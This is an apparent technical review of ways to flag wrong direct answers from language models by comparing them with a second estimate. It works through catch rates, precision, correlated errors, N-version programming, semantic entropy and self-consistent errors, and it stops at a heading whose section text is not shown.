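# Catching the errors of a fast answer with a second estimate: resampling, paraphrase, output abstraction and chain-of-thought compared

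## The fast answer, the check and the two rates that judge it

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. It can answer a question immediately or write out its working first. An immediate answer takes little compute and is often right, but a wrong one is usually just as fluent as a right one and comes with no warning. One remedy is to get a second estimate of the answer in another way and compare the two. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the system can spend more effort on the question or pass it to a person.

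The *fast path* is the process that gives an answer directly, without written reasoning. A *check* is a second process that estimates the answer, or some property of it, to compare with the fast answer. An *alarm* is a signal that the fast answer may be wrong, and a check usually raises one by disagreeing. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 might return 418 on the fast path, when the right answer is 408.

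### How a model answers directly

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. For each new token the model makes one forward pass, a single run of the input through all the layers of its network, and the pass ends in a probability for every token it knows. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes the probability of a whole output *y* of *n* tokens, given the input *x*, as a product:

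p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

So generating *n* tokens takes *n* passes. A direct answer to 17 × 24 takes perhaps one to three tokens, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens, and the model has to do all the arithmetic in those few passes. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) likens this to mental arithmetic, where people can get the result of a simple operation without consciously working through any steps.

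How the system picks a token depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer each time, apart from small hardware effects. Above 0 it draws at random. For a temperature *T*, the system raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives 418 a probability of 50%, 408 a probability of 35% and 398 a probability of 15%. At temperature 1 the system draws with those probabilities. At 0.5 they become about 63%, 31% and 6%, and at 2 they become about 42%, 35% and 23%. 418 remains the most probable at every temperature, but at any temperature above 0 the system will sometimes pick 408.

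Some evidence suggests that 418 is a realistic error, since only its middle digit is wrong. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024), two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to multiply numbers of three to five digits. Their accuracy exceeded 95% on the first and last digits of the product but fell to about 10% in the middle. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports a different pattern for Llama 2, which saw only a few example problems in its prompt. Asked for 592 × 392 (232,064), it got the first digit right with confidence but failed on the last, which requires only 2 × 2. These results therefore don't establish a general pattern. Both also come from small models of 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how often a large current model gets a two-digit product wrong.

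With written reasoning, the model might work out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. Each line becomes part of the input for later passes, so by the end the model only has to add two numbers that are already in the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a longer path of tokens from the question to the answer, along which the probabilities narrow until the right answer becomes more likely.

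### Why systems keep a fast path

If reasoning helps, a system could reason every time instead of answering directly. But reasoning requires the model to write more tokens, which increases both delay and cost.

*When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models, one that writes brief working and one that reasons at length. On AIME24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, the brief model, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, solved 22.7% of the problems in at least one of three attempts, using an average of 1,057 tokens per response. The longer-reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen, solved 46.0% but used 14,195 tokens, more than thirteen times as many. On the much easier grade-school problems of GSM-Plus, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct did better, solving 84.3% with 360 tokens, compared with 79.4% with 590 for R1-Distill-Qwen. A direct answer with no working would use even fewer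 tokens and probably do worse on AIME24. Long reasoning helps on hard questions, but on easy ones it can use more tokens without improving accuracy. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which purely fast models may skip steps they need, while slow ones suffer from delay and overthinking.

Developers can set the reasoning effort of current models anywhere from none to high, but it is difficult to know which questions are hard. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) points out that people shift between quick and careful thinking as the situation demands, and that language models do not switch by themselves in the same way. Shim and colleagues train a model to choose whether to reason on each question, so switching is at least partly learnable. Another way to switch is to use an alarm.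 The model answers fast, the answer is checked, and the model reasons at length only if the check flags the answer.

The words "fast" and "slow" come from psychology. Daniel Kahneman, in *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, divides thought between System 1, which works automatically and with little effort, and System 2, which gives attention to effortful work such as a long computation. He calls the two systems useful fictions, but Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that nobody has shown that the features usually bundled together (consciousness, efficiency, intention, control) occur together, and that psychology should drop the typology. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, had already replied to earlier critics that they were attacking a generic theory. In their own narrower version, quick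 autonomous processes supply a default answer, and the other kind of thinking is defined by its load on working memory and its use of hypotheticals. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, keeps a revised two-process model but finds no solid ground for the belief that some answers are beyond the reach of fast thinking, whereas Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, see abundant evidence of such limits in research on how people work out what others think. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, warn that the labels give an algorithm no scientific validity, and computer scientists apply them inconsistently: *Agentic Large Language Models* puts direct answering under System 1, while Roitman calls all language models System 2 machines because they write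 one token at a time. A check can be built without settling most of this debate, so it is enough here to use the plainer distinction of whether a model wrote out reasoning before its answer.

### Four ways to get a second estimate

*Resampling* means asking the same model the same question several times, at a temperature above 0, and counting how many answers agree. A *paraphrase check* means asking the question in other words, for instance how many pencils there are in 24 boxes of 17, and comparing the answers. *Output abstraction* (the term has no settled meaning in the literature) means asking for the answer in a different, usually coarser form, such as a range, a remainder or a yes or no, and testing whether the fast answer fits it. A *step-by-step check* means having the model write out its reasoning before it answers, then comparing that answer with the fast one.

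Kahneman uses 17 × 24 as an example of slow thinking, and he describes a human version of output abstraction. Before doing any work, he says, a reader has a vague sense of the range, enough to reject 123 and 12,609 immediately but not 568. That range would also let 418 through. Asking whether the product is divisible by 4 would work better, because the correct answer, 408, is divisible by 4 and 418 is not. But the model has to answer that question correctly, and if it repeats the fast answer's mistake, the check won't detect the error.

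### Counting the alarms

A check's *catch rate* is the share of wrong fast answers on which it raises an alarm, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of right fast answers on which it raises one. Judging a check requires both rates, because a check can catch every error by always raising an alarm, or avoid all false alarms by never raising one.

Anyone who has to act on the alarms will want a third number, *precision*, which is the share of alarms raised on answers that are wrong. Precision depends on the base rate, or how common errors are, more than most people expect.

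A check with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, run on 1,000 fast answers of which 200 are wrong, would raise an alarm on 120 of the wrong answers and 80 of the 800 right ones. Its precision would be 60%, since 120 of the 200 alarms are true. If a better model got only 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, the same check, with the same two rates, would raise 30 true alarms and 95 false ones, and its precision would drop to 24%.

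| | 200 wrong in 1,000 | 50 wrong in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 120 | 30 |
| Errors missed | 80 | 20 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Right answers left alone | 720 | 855 |
| Precision | 60% | 24% |
| Accuracy of this check | 84% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of a check that never raises an alarm | 80% | 95% |

In general, if a share *b* of the fast answers is wrong, and the check has catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

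precision = b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·f)

With these two rates, false alarms outnumber true ones when fewer than one answer in seven is wrong. If 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong and the catch rate stays the same, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 2% to bring precision back to 60%. A team that upgrades its model but keeps its old check may therefore find that its reviewers spend most of their time on correct answers.

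The last two rows of the table show why accuracy, the share of all answers that the check classifies correctly, is a poor way to judge it. When the number of errors falls from 200 to 50, the check's accuracy rises from 84% to 88.5%, but its alarms become much less reliable. In the second column, a check that never raises an alarm is more accurate, at 95%, though it catches no errors. Roitman makes the same point with e-mail. If 80% of messages are spam, a filter that gives every message the same score and calls them all spam is 80% accurate, and a filter that can tell messages apart may be no more accurate.

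A check can raise few false alarms and still miss most errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had the model Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions directly at temperature 0, and 75.5% of its answers were right. They then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether it was correct. It confirmed 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones, so this self-review has a false-alarm rate of 2% and a catch rate of 32%. (Kumaran and colleagues treat "correct" as the signal, so what they call a false alarm is an error that the check missed.) Per 1,000 questions, it would raise about 78 true alarms and 15 false ones, a precision of about 84%, and miss about 167 errors. Its accuracy is about 82%, even though it misses two thirds of the errors. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the two rates stayed the same,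 its precision would be about 46%.

Many checks produce a graded score instead of a yes or no, such as the share of resamples that disagree with the fast answer. Such a score is usually summarized by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two wrong answers have warning scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, then the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. For trivia, Kumaran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.76 for the probability that Gemma assigned to the tokens of its answer, and 0.74 for the confidence it stated in words.

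A yes-or-no alarm also has an AUROC, equal to (1 + c − f)/2. It is 0.75 for the check in the table and 0.65 for Gemma's review of its own answers. Neither figure depends on the base rate, so AUROC is useful for comparing checks on the same set of answers, but it does not show what share of alarms will be true. For a graded score, AUROC also combines results from every possible alarm threshold, whereas a working system has to use one.

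## Why a check misses the errors it shares with the fast answer

A check that raises an alarm whenever its answer differs from the fast one misses an error only when it gives the same wrong answer. If the fast path returns 418 for 17 × 24, a check that also returns 418 raises no alarm. A check that returns the correct answer, 408, does raise one, and so does a check that returns 398, even though 398 is also wrong. A check can therefore make many mistakes and still catch most errors, as long as it makes different mistakes from the fast path. However, a check that makes more mistakes will also raise more false alarms when the fast answer is right.

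### Deriving the two rates

Suppose that every question has exactly one right answer and that the system can tell when two answers are the same. The second condition takes some care in practice. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) converts answers such as "42", "42.0" and "The answer is 42" to a single form before comparing them, so that a difference in wording doesn't count as a disagreement.

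When the fast answer is wrong, the check raises an alarm unless it gives that same wrong answer. Reading the vertical bar as "given that",

catch rate = 1 − P(check gives the same wrong answer | fast answer wrong)

When the fast answer is right, a check that disagrees must be wrong, and a check that is wrong must disagree. So

false-alarm rate = P(check wrong | fast answer right)

To calculate either rate, let *b* be the share of questions that the fast path gets wrong, as in the formula for precision, and *e* the share that the check gets wrong. Let *j* be the share that both get wrong, and *s* the share of those joint errors that are *collisions*, meaning that the two wrong answers are the same. Then

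c = 1 − j·s / b

f = (e − j) / (1 − b)

Here *j·s* is the share of all questions on which the check misses an error, and *e* − *j* is the share on which only the check is wrong.

Suppose a fast path and two possible checks each get 20% of questions wrong. The first check shares most of the fast path's errors. Both are wrong on 16.8% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 90% of those. This check's catch rate is 1 − 0.168 × 0.9 / 0.2, or about 24%, and its false-alarm rate is (0.2 − 0.168) / 0.8, or 4%. The second check and the fast path are both wrong on only 7.2% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on half of those. The second check's catch rate is 1 − 0.072 × 0.5 / 0.2, or 82%, and its false-alarm rate is (0.2 − 0.072) / 0.8, or 16%.

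| Per 1,000 questions | Errors mostly shared | Errors mostly separate |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, same answer (no alarm) | 151 | 36 |
| Both wrong, different answers (true alarm) | 17 | 36 |
| Only the fast path wrong (true alarm) | 32 | 128 |
| Only the check wrong (false alarm) | 32 | 128 |
| Both right (no alarm) | 768 | 672 |
| Catch rate | 24% | 82% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 16% |
| Precision | 60% | 56% |

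The second check catches more than three times as many errors and raises four times as many false alarms, both for the same reason. If a check is wrong on 200 questions in 1,000, and fewer of those errors fall on questions that the fast path also gets wrong, more must fall on questions that the fast path gets right, where each one raises a false alarm. A check that always repeated the fast answer would raise no alarms, while a check that was never wrong on the same questions as the fast path would catch every error and raise a false alarm on 25% of the right answers.

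At a fixed accuracy, making a check's errors less correlated with those of the fast answer raises both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate. Lowering false alarms without losing catches requires a more accurate check, or a further check of the answers it flags. Suppose the second check made fewer errors on the questions that the fast path gets right, lowering its overall error rate from 20% to 10%, while the joint errors stayed the same. It would still catch 82% of the errors, but its false-alarm rate would fall from 16% to 3.5% and its precision would rise to 85%.

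Collisions are a partial exception. If two processes still fail on the same questions but give the same wrong answer less often, the catch rate rises and the false-alarm rate doesn't change. How much the catch rate can rise depends on the form of the answer. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always collide, so the second check's catch rate on such questions would be 64% instead of 82%. Numerical questions leave more room for two errors to differ.

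Precision is nearly the same for the two checks, and slightly higher for the first. When the fast path and the check are equally accurate, the number of questions only the fast path gets wrong equals the number only the check gets wrong, so at least half of the alarms are true however much the errors overlap. AUROC separates the checks better, at 0.60 for the first and 0.83 for the second by the formula for a yes-or-no alarm.

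### How much a further sample adds

If one extra estimate helps, several ought to help more, but correlation limits the gain here as well. For two processes that are equally often wrong, the correlation ρ of their errors is

ρ = (j − b²) / (b(1 − b))

The error correlation between a check and the fast path is 0 when an error by one makes the other no more or less likely to be wrong, and 1 when they are always wrong together. The two checks above have error correlations of 0.8 and 0.2 with the fast path.

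Now take *K* estimates that all vary by the same amount, with variance σ², and suppose that each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of *K* terms of σ² and *K*(*K* − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by *K*² gives the variance of their average, σ²(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) / *K*. The average of *n* independent estimates has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the correlated ones are worth:

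effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

As *K* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Estimates drawn | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.53 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| 8 | 3.33 | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| 32 | 4.44 | 1.84 | 1.24 |
| No limit | 5 | 1.89 | 1.25 |

The middle column uses a correlation from a real system. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied a training method in which a model writes several solutions to the same mathematics problem and an automatic verifier marks each one right or wrong. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote eight solutions to each of 24,998 problems. The verifier's errors within these groups of eight had a correlation of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56), so eight verdicts were worth about 1.7 independent ones.

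This study measured the correlation between a single verifier's errors on different solutions to the same problem. The correlation between the errors of a model's fast answers and those of a second estimate could be higher or lower. Some of the correlation in the study probably comes from the form of the answer. It was close to zero when the answer contained a unit written as text, about 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots, which are harder for a rule-based program to parse. Xin also cites work by Kohli (2026) that is closer to using several checks on one answer. In that work, a panel of nine language models judging the same items provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

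Xin did not separate out the effect of shared difficulty, and pointed out that mixing easy and hard problems produces a correlation even when the errors on each problem are independent. The same would happen with a fast path and a check. Suppose a quarter of the questions are hard, and each process independently gets 80% of those wrong and all the others right. Each is then wrong on 20% of all questions, and both are wrong on 16%, four times the 4% that independence across the whole set would give. The correlation is 0.75 although neither process influences the other. Anyone relying on the check's alarms would miss just as many errors as if the same overlap came from a shared source of mistakes.

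The formula is also limited because it describes random variation around an average and leaves out any error in the average itself. Mouzouni argues that separate calls to a fixed model are close to independent for a given question, so eight samples can count as about eight. But all eight reflect what this model tends to answer. If 418 is its most probable answer, taking more samples makes it more certain that 418 wins the count. In the worst case, a *self-consistent error*, the model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, so taking more samples cannot reveal the error.

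### Programs written independently

Software engineers ran into this problem decades earlier with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the method to 1978. Its use was mostly limited to safety-critical work because writing every program several times was expensive, but Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

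With two versions of a program there is no majority, so the system can only raise an alarm when they disagree. The control system for the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, leaving the crew with backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Both examples come from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), which tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

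In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor, and to report 240 intermediate results. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out faults common to all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 results differed from a trusted reference program's.

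The individual programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 cases, a difference of about 100 standard deviations. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

One of the Irvine programs failed on only 97 of the million cases. One of the Virginia programs failed on 94 of those 97, although it failed on only 0.23% of cases overall. Used as a check on the Irvine program, the Virginia program would have been right on 99.8% of all cases but on only three of the 97 that the Irvine program got wrong.

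About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. The specification was clear on both points. In other cases, programs failed together because the same inputs happened to trigger apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults further and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the correlated failures.

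Proponents of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students, objected strongly to the experiment. They argued that the experiment's students had followed a casual process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In a study of their own, they had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, since different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA study had not tested for independence. They also cited a NASA study of twenty programs, led by David Eckhardt, which had one of the critics on its team and had also rejected independence. This replication makes it hard to blame the result on the students' working methods. In a later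 paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the NASA group treated the value of redundant software as dependent on how independent the failures are.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the coincident errors are similar, whereas the experiment counted any two failures on the same case. In the terms used here, the experiment measured joint errors and Joseph was asking about collisions. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a majority has failed anyway, because it gives no output. That is a fair answer for a system that must keep running, but it doesn't answer the objection for a check, since two different wrong answers raise an alarm. They also reported that a recount with a separate vote on each of the 241 results gave the same outcome. Each result was a yes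 or a no, so two wrong values for the same result had to be equal, which suggests that the programs usually went wrong in the same places.

The extra versions still helped. A single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, and a vote among three failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on roughly 0.0001%. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested, and claimed only that calculations based on independence can overestimate reliability.

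### Second guesses by the same person

Asking a language model twice is more like asking one person twice than like asking 27 programmers. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Half had to make a second, different guess immediately, and the other half three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Compared with the gain from averaging with another person's guess, the gain was about a tenth as large when people guessed again immediately and about a third as large after three weeks.

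Averaging works best when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, which psychologists call *bracketing*. Suppose someone estimates 17 × 24, which is 408, first as 418 and then as 428. The average is 423, which is off by 15, the mean of the two errors. If the second estimate is 388 instead, the individual errors are still 10 and 20, but the average is 403, which is off by only 5. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) assume that people who answer the same question twice draw on roughly the same knowledge. The random part of the error then changes, but the systematic part, the tendency to guess too high or too low, stays about the same.

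They therefore tried to change the knowledge that people used. In Basel, 101 students estimated the dates of 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century, then estimated each date again. Fifty-one were simply asked for a second estimate. The other fifty had to assume that their first estimate was off, think of reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too high or too low, and use that reasoning to make a second estimate.

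| Second estimate | Gain in accuracy from averaging | Estimates on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, asked again | 0.3 percentage points | 7.9% |
| Same person, changed assumptions | 4.1 percentage points | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1 percentage points | 17.6% |

On these figures, a second opinion from the same person helped a little over half as much as another person's opinion if it rested on different assumptions, and almost not at all otherwise. Of the fifty students who changed their assumptions, 36 did better by averaging, but 12 did worse. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) later treated the passage of time and deliberate self-contradiction as two ways to make one person's errors more varied.

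White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, dispute that the instructions helped. Herzog and Hertwig had measured each person's gain as the median over the 40 dates. A student who repeats the first answer on more than half of the dates has a median gain of zero, whatever happens on the others, and students who were simply asked again were free to repeat their first answers. When White and Antonakis used measures of accuracy that do not depend on the share of repeated answers, the difference between the two groups disappeared. They suggest that people may have some sense of when they cannot improve on their first answer, and change it in those cases only if told to.

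This weakens the evidence that changed assumptions give better averages. The bracketing rates have a similar problem, because a repeated answer can never fall on the other side of the truth. When the second estimate is used as an alarm, however, the number of changed answers is part of the result, because a repeated answer raises no alarm. Neither paper measures whether the additional changes fell mainly on dates that the students had wrong, so nobody can calculate a catch rate or a false-alarm rate from either paper.

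### A fresh reader for a model's own program

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) cite Knight and Leveson and study the same question in language models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small software services from written specifications, along with tests for its own code. The same model then wrote a second set of tests in a fresh context without access to the first set, working first from the specification alone and then with the code in view. Sion and April compared the two sets on 46 faults planted in reference versions of the services.

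The model's original tests detected 85.1% of the planted faults, averaged over five runs, and the tests from the fresh context detected 95.4%. This is not quite a comparison of two answers, because a test suite misses a fault by never exercising it, but a shared blind spot still lets errors through. On one service, the original tests never detected two faults in how the program tied certain keys to a user, although the model had programmed that behaviour correctly. The fresh verifier also did extra work, and in its second phase it saw altered programs that its own tests had failed to reject, so some of the gain may come from that work rather than from independence.

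Tests from GPT-5.5, a different company's model, detected 85.1%, no more than the original tests. Sion and April had only one pair of models, so they could not tell whether using a different provider adds nothing or whether GPT-5.5 was worse at the task.

The fresh verifier caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. The model wrote 15 programs, five for each service, and all of them were correct and passed the model's own tests. The fresh verifier's tests would have blocked eight of them, even after Sion and April fixed a defect in their test software that had inflated the number. Most of the faulty tests required behavior that the specification leaves open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the system cannot encode. Two readers can disagree on such points and both be correct.

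## Checking by asking the same question again

Resampling is the easiest of the four checks to set up. The system keeps the fast answer and samples *K* more. It groups answers that mean the same and calculates the share of samples in the fast answer's group. This share is the *agreement*, and the system raises an alarm when it falls below a chosen threshold. If the fast answer to 17 × 24 is 418 and five samples return 418, 408, 418, 418 and 398, the agreement is 60%. The system would accept 418 if the rule required a majority, but would raise an alarm if it required 80%.

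### Sampling answers and sampling reasoning

The usual name for this approach, self-consistency, comes from a method with a different purpose. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning 40 times for each question, then discarded the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Those models are long out of date, but the argument behind the method is still relevant here. Wang and colleagues expected correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer more often than faulty ones. For example, to multiply 17 by 24, one sample might compute 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 and another 20 × 24 − 3 × 24. Both give 408, but a slip in one is unlikely to produce the same wrong number as a slip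 in the other.

Samples from the fast path contain no reasoning that could vary in this way, and differ only by the random draw. For a one-token answer at temperature 1, the agreement among samples only estimates the probability that the model assigned to 418, which a developer who can see the token probabilities can read directly. Sampling helps when the provider hides the probabilities, or when an answer can be worded in so many ways that no single probability covers them all.

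### Semantic entropy

Converting answers to a single form before comparing them, as Mouzouni does, works for numbers but not for sentences. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) compares meanings instead. Its method samples several answers, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and adds up the probabilities within each group. It then computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

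semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. If 418 has a probability of 70%, 408 has 20% and 398 has 10%, it is 0.80 (using natural logarithms). If all three are equally likely, it is 1.10. Unlike the agreement, semantic entropy doesn't depend on which group contains the fast answer, so it would still be 0.80 if 408 had 70% and 418 had 20%.

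Requiring implication in both directions makes the grouping strict. "Darwin was born in Shrewsbury in 1809" implies "Darwin was born in 1809", but not the reverse, so the method would put the two in different groups. If only some of a model's samples add the place, the model could then seem uncertain about a date it always gets right.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the method to detect confabulations, their term for arbitrary wrong answers. They describe these as only a subset of hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. If a model gives the same wrong answer, 418, every time, the error is not arbitrary, so it is not the kind they set out to detect.

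### What extra samples can change

Suppose the model gives 418 in 70% of samples, and the system raises an alarm when 418 lacks a majority. With five samples, this happens when 418 comes up zero, one or two times:

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ ≈ 0.16

With 15 samples, the chance of an alarm drops to 5%. For an answer that the model gives less than half the time, more samples raise the chance of an alarm.

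| How often the model gives the fast answer | Alarm with 1 sample | Alarm with 5 | Alarm with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of samples | 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% of samples | 60% | 68% | 79% |

The arithmetic is the same whether 418 is right or wrong. If the model gave the right answer, 408, in 70% of samples, the rule would raise a false alarm just as often, 16% of the time with five samples and 5% with 15. Resampling measures how much a model's answers vary, so it works as a check only to the extent that its answers vary more when the fast answer is wrong.

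Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, express this limit as a formula. They treat the share of samples that give an answer as the confidence in it, and compare that confidence with 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer that the model gives with probability *p*, the expected squared error after *n* samples is

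p(1 − p)/n + (p − correct)²

where *correct* is 1 or 0. The part divided by *n* is the *estimation error*, which comes from drawing only a few samples. The rest is the *model error*, and *n* does not appear in it. For the wrong answer 418 with *p* = 0.7, the estimation error falls from 0.042 with five samples to 0.014 with 15, but the model error stays at 0.49. Zhou and colleagues also propose a method that needs at least 50% fewer samples for the same accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. One part of it adds up the probabilities of the different reasoning paths instead of counting samples. This shrinks the estimation error faster but leaves the model error as it was.

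### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer every time they are asked. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. Two answers counted as the same if each implied the other. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 were the same, they called it a self-consistent error. They called all other wrong answers inconsistent errors.

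Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on these settings. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a wrong answer with probability 90% and a single alternative with probability 10%. All 15 samples then repeat the wrong answer 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the 90% becomes about 99%, and all 15 samples repeat the wrong answer 83% of the time. A higher temperature would therefore reveal some self-consistent errors, but it would also make right answers vary more.

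Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from SciQ, which covers science, and TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors. In the earlier example of a model upgrade, the check's two rates stayed the same by assumption, and only its precision fell. With resampling, the catch rate would probably fall as well. All nine models date from 2024, so the study doesn't show whether the trend holds for current ones.

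They then tested how well different warning scores distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. Besides semantic entropy, they tried the average probability of the answer's tokens and the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct. They also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal states (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output). The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and both question sets.

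| Warning score | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes of that model and a second one | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors very well but did no better than guessing on self-consistent ones. This failure largely follows from the definition, because an error counts as self-consistent only if all the samples agree. Its entropy is then close to zero, while some right answers vary across samples and get a higher warning score, which can push the AUROC below 0.5. The other scores do not count samples, so their drop in performance is more informative. Even in the model's internal states, self-consistent errors were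 harder to tell from right answers than inconsistent errors were.

A different model often does not share the error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's internal states, and combined its score with that of a probe trained on the first model's internal states. This raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.01 to 0.08. The gain was 0.05 to 0.10 when they trained the probes on one question set and tested them on the other.

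Some of this gain may come from using a better model rather than a different one. With Qwen2.5-7B as the first model, adding a small Llama model raised the AUROC on SciQ from 0.83 to 0.85, and adding a large one raised it to 0.88. Adding Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family, raised it to 0.87, but the best weighting then gave no weight to the first model's internal states. The method also requires access to internal states and a set of answers marked right or wrong.

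In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) used only the text of the answers to compare ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models of similar size from different companies. Across ten tasks, a score that included disagreement between models ranked errors better than one based on a single model's samples. Disagreement between models separated wrong answers from right ones best when the first model's own samples agreed with each other, which is when resampling gives little or no warning.

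### An audit of agreement on hard questions

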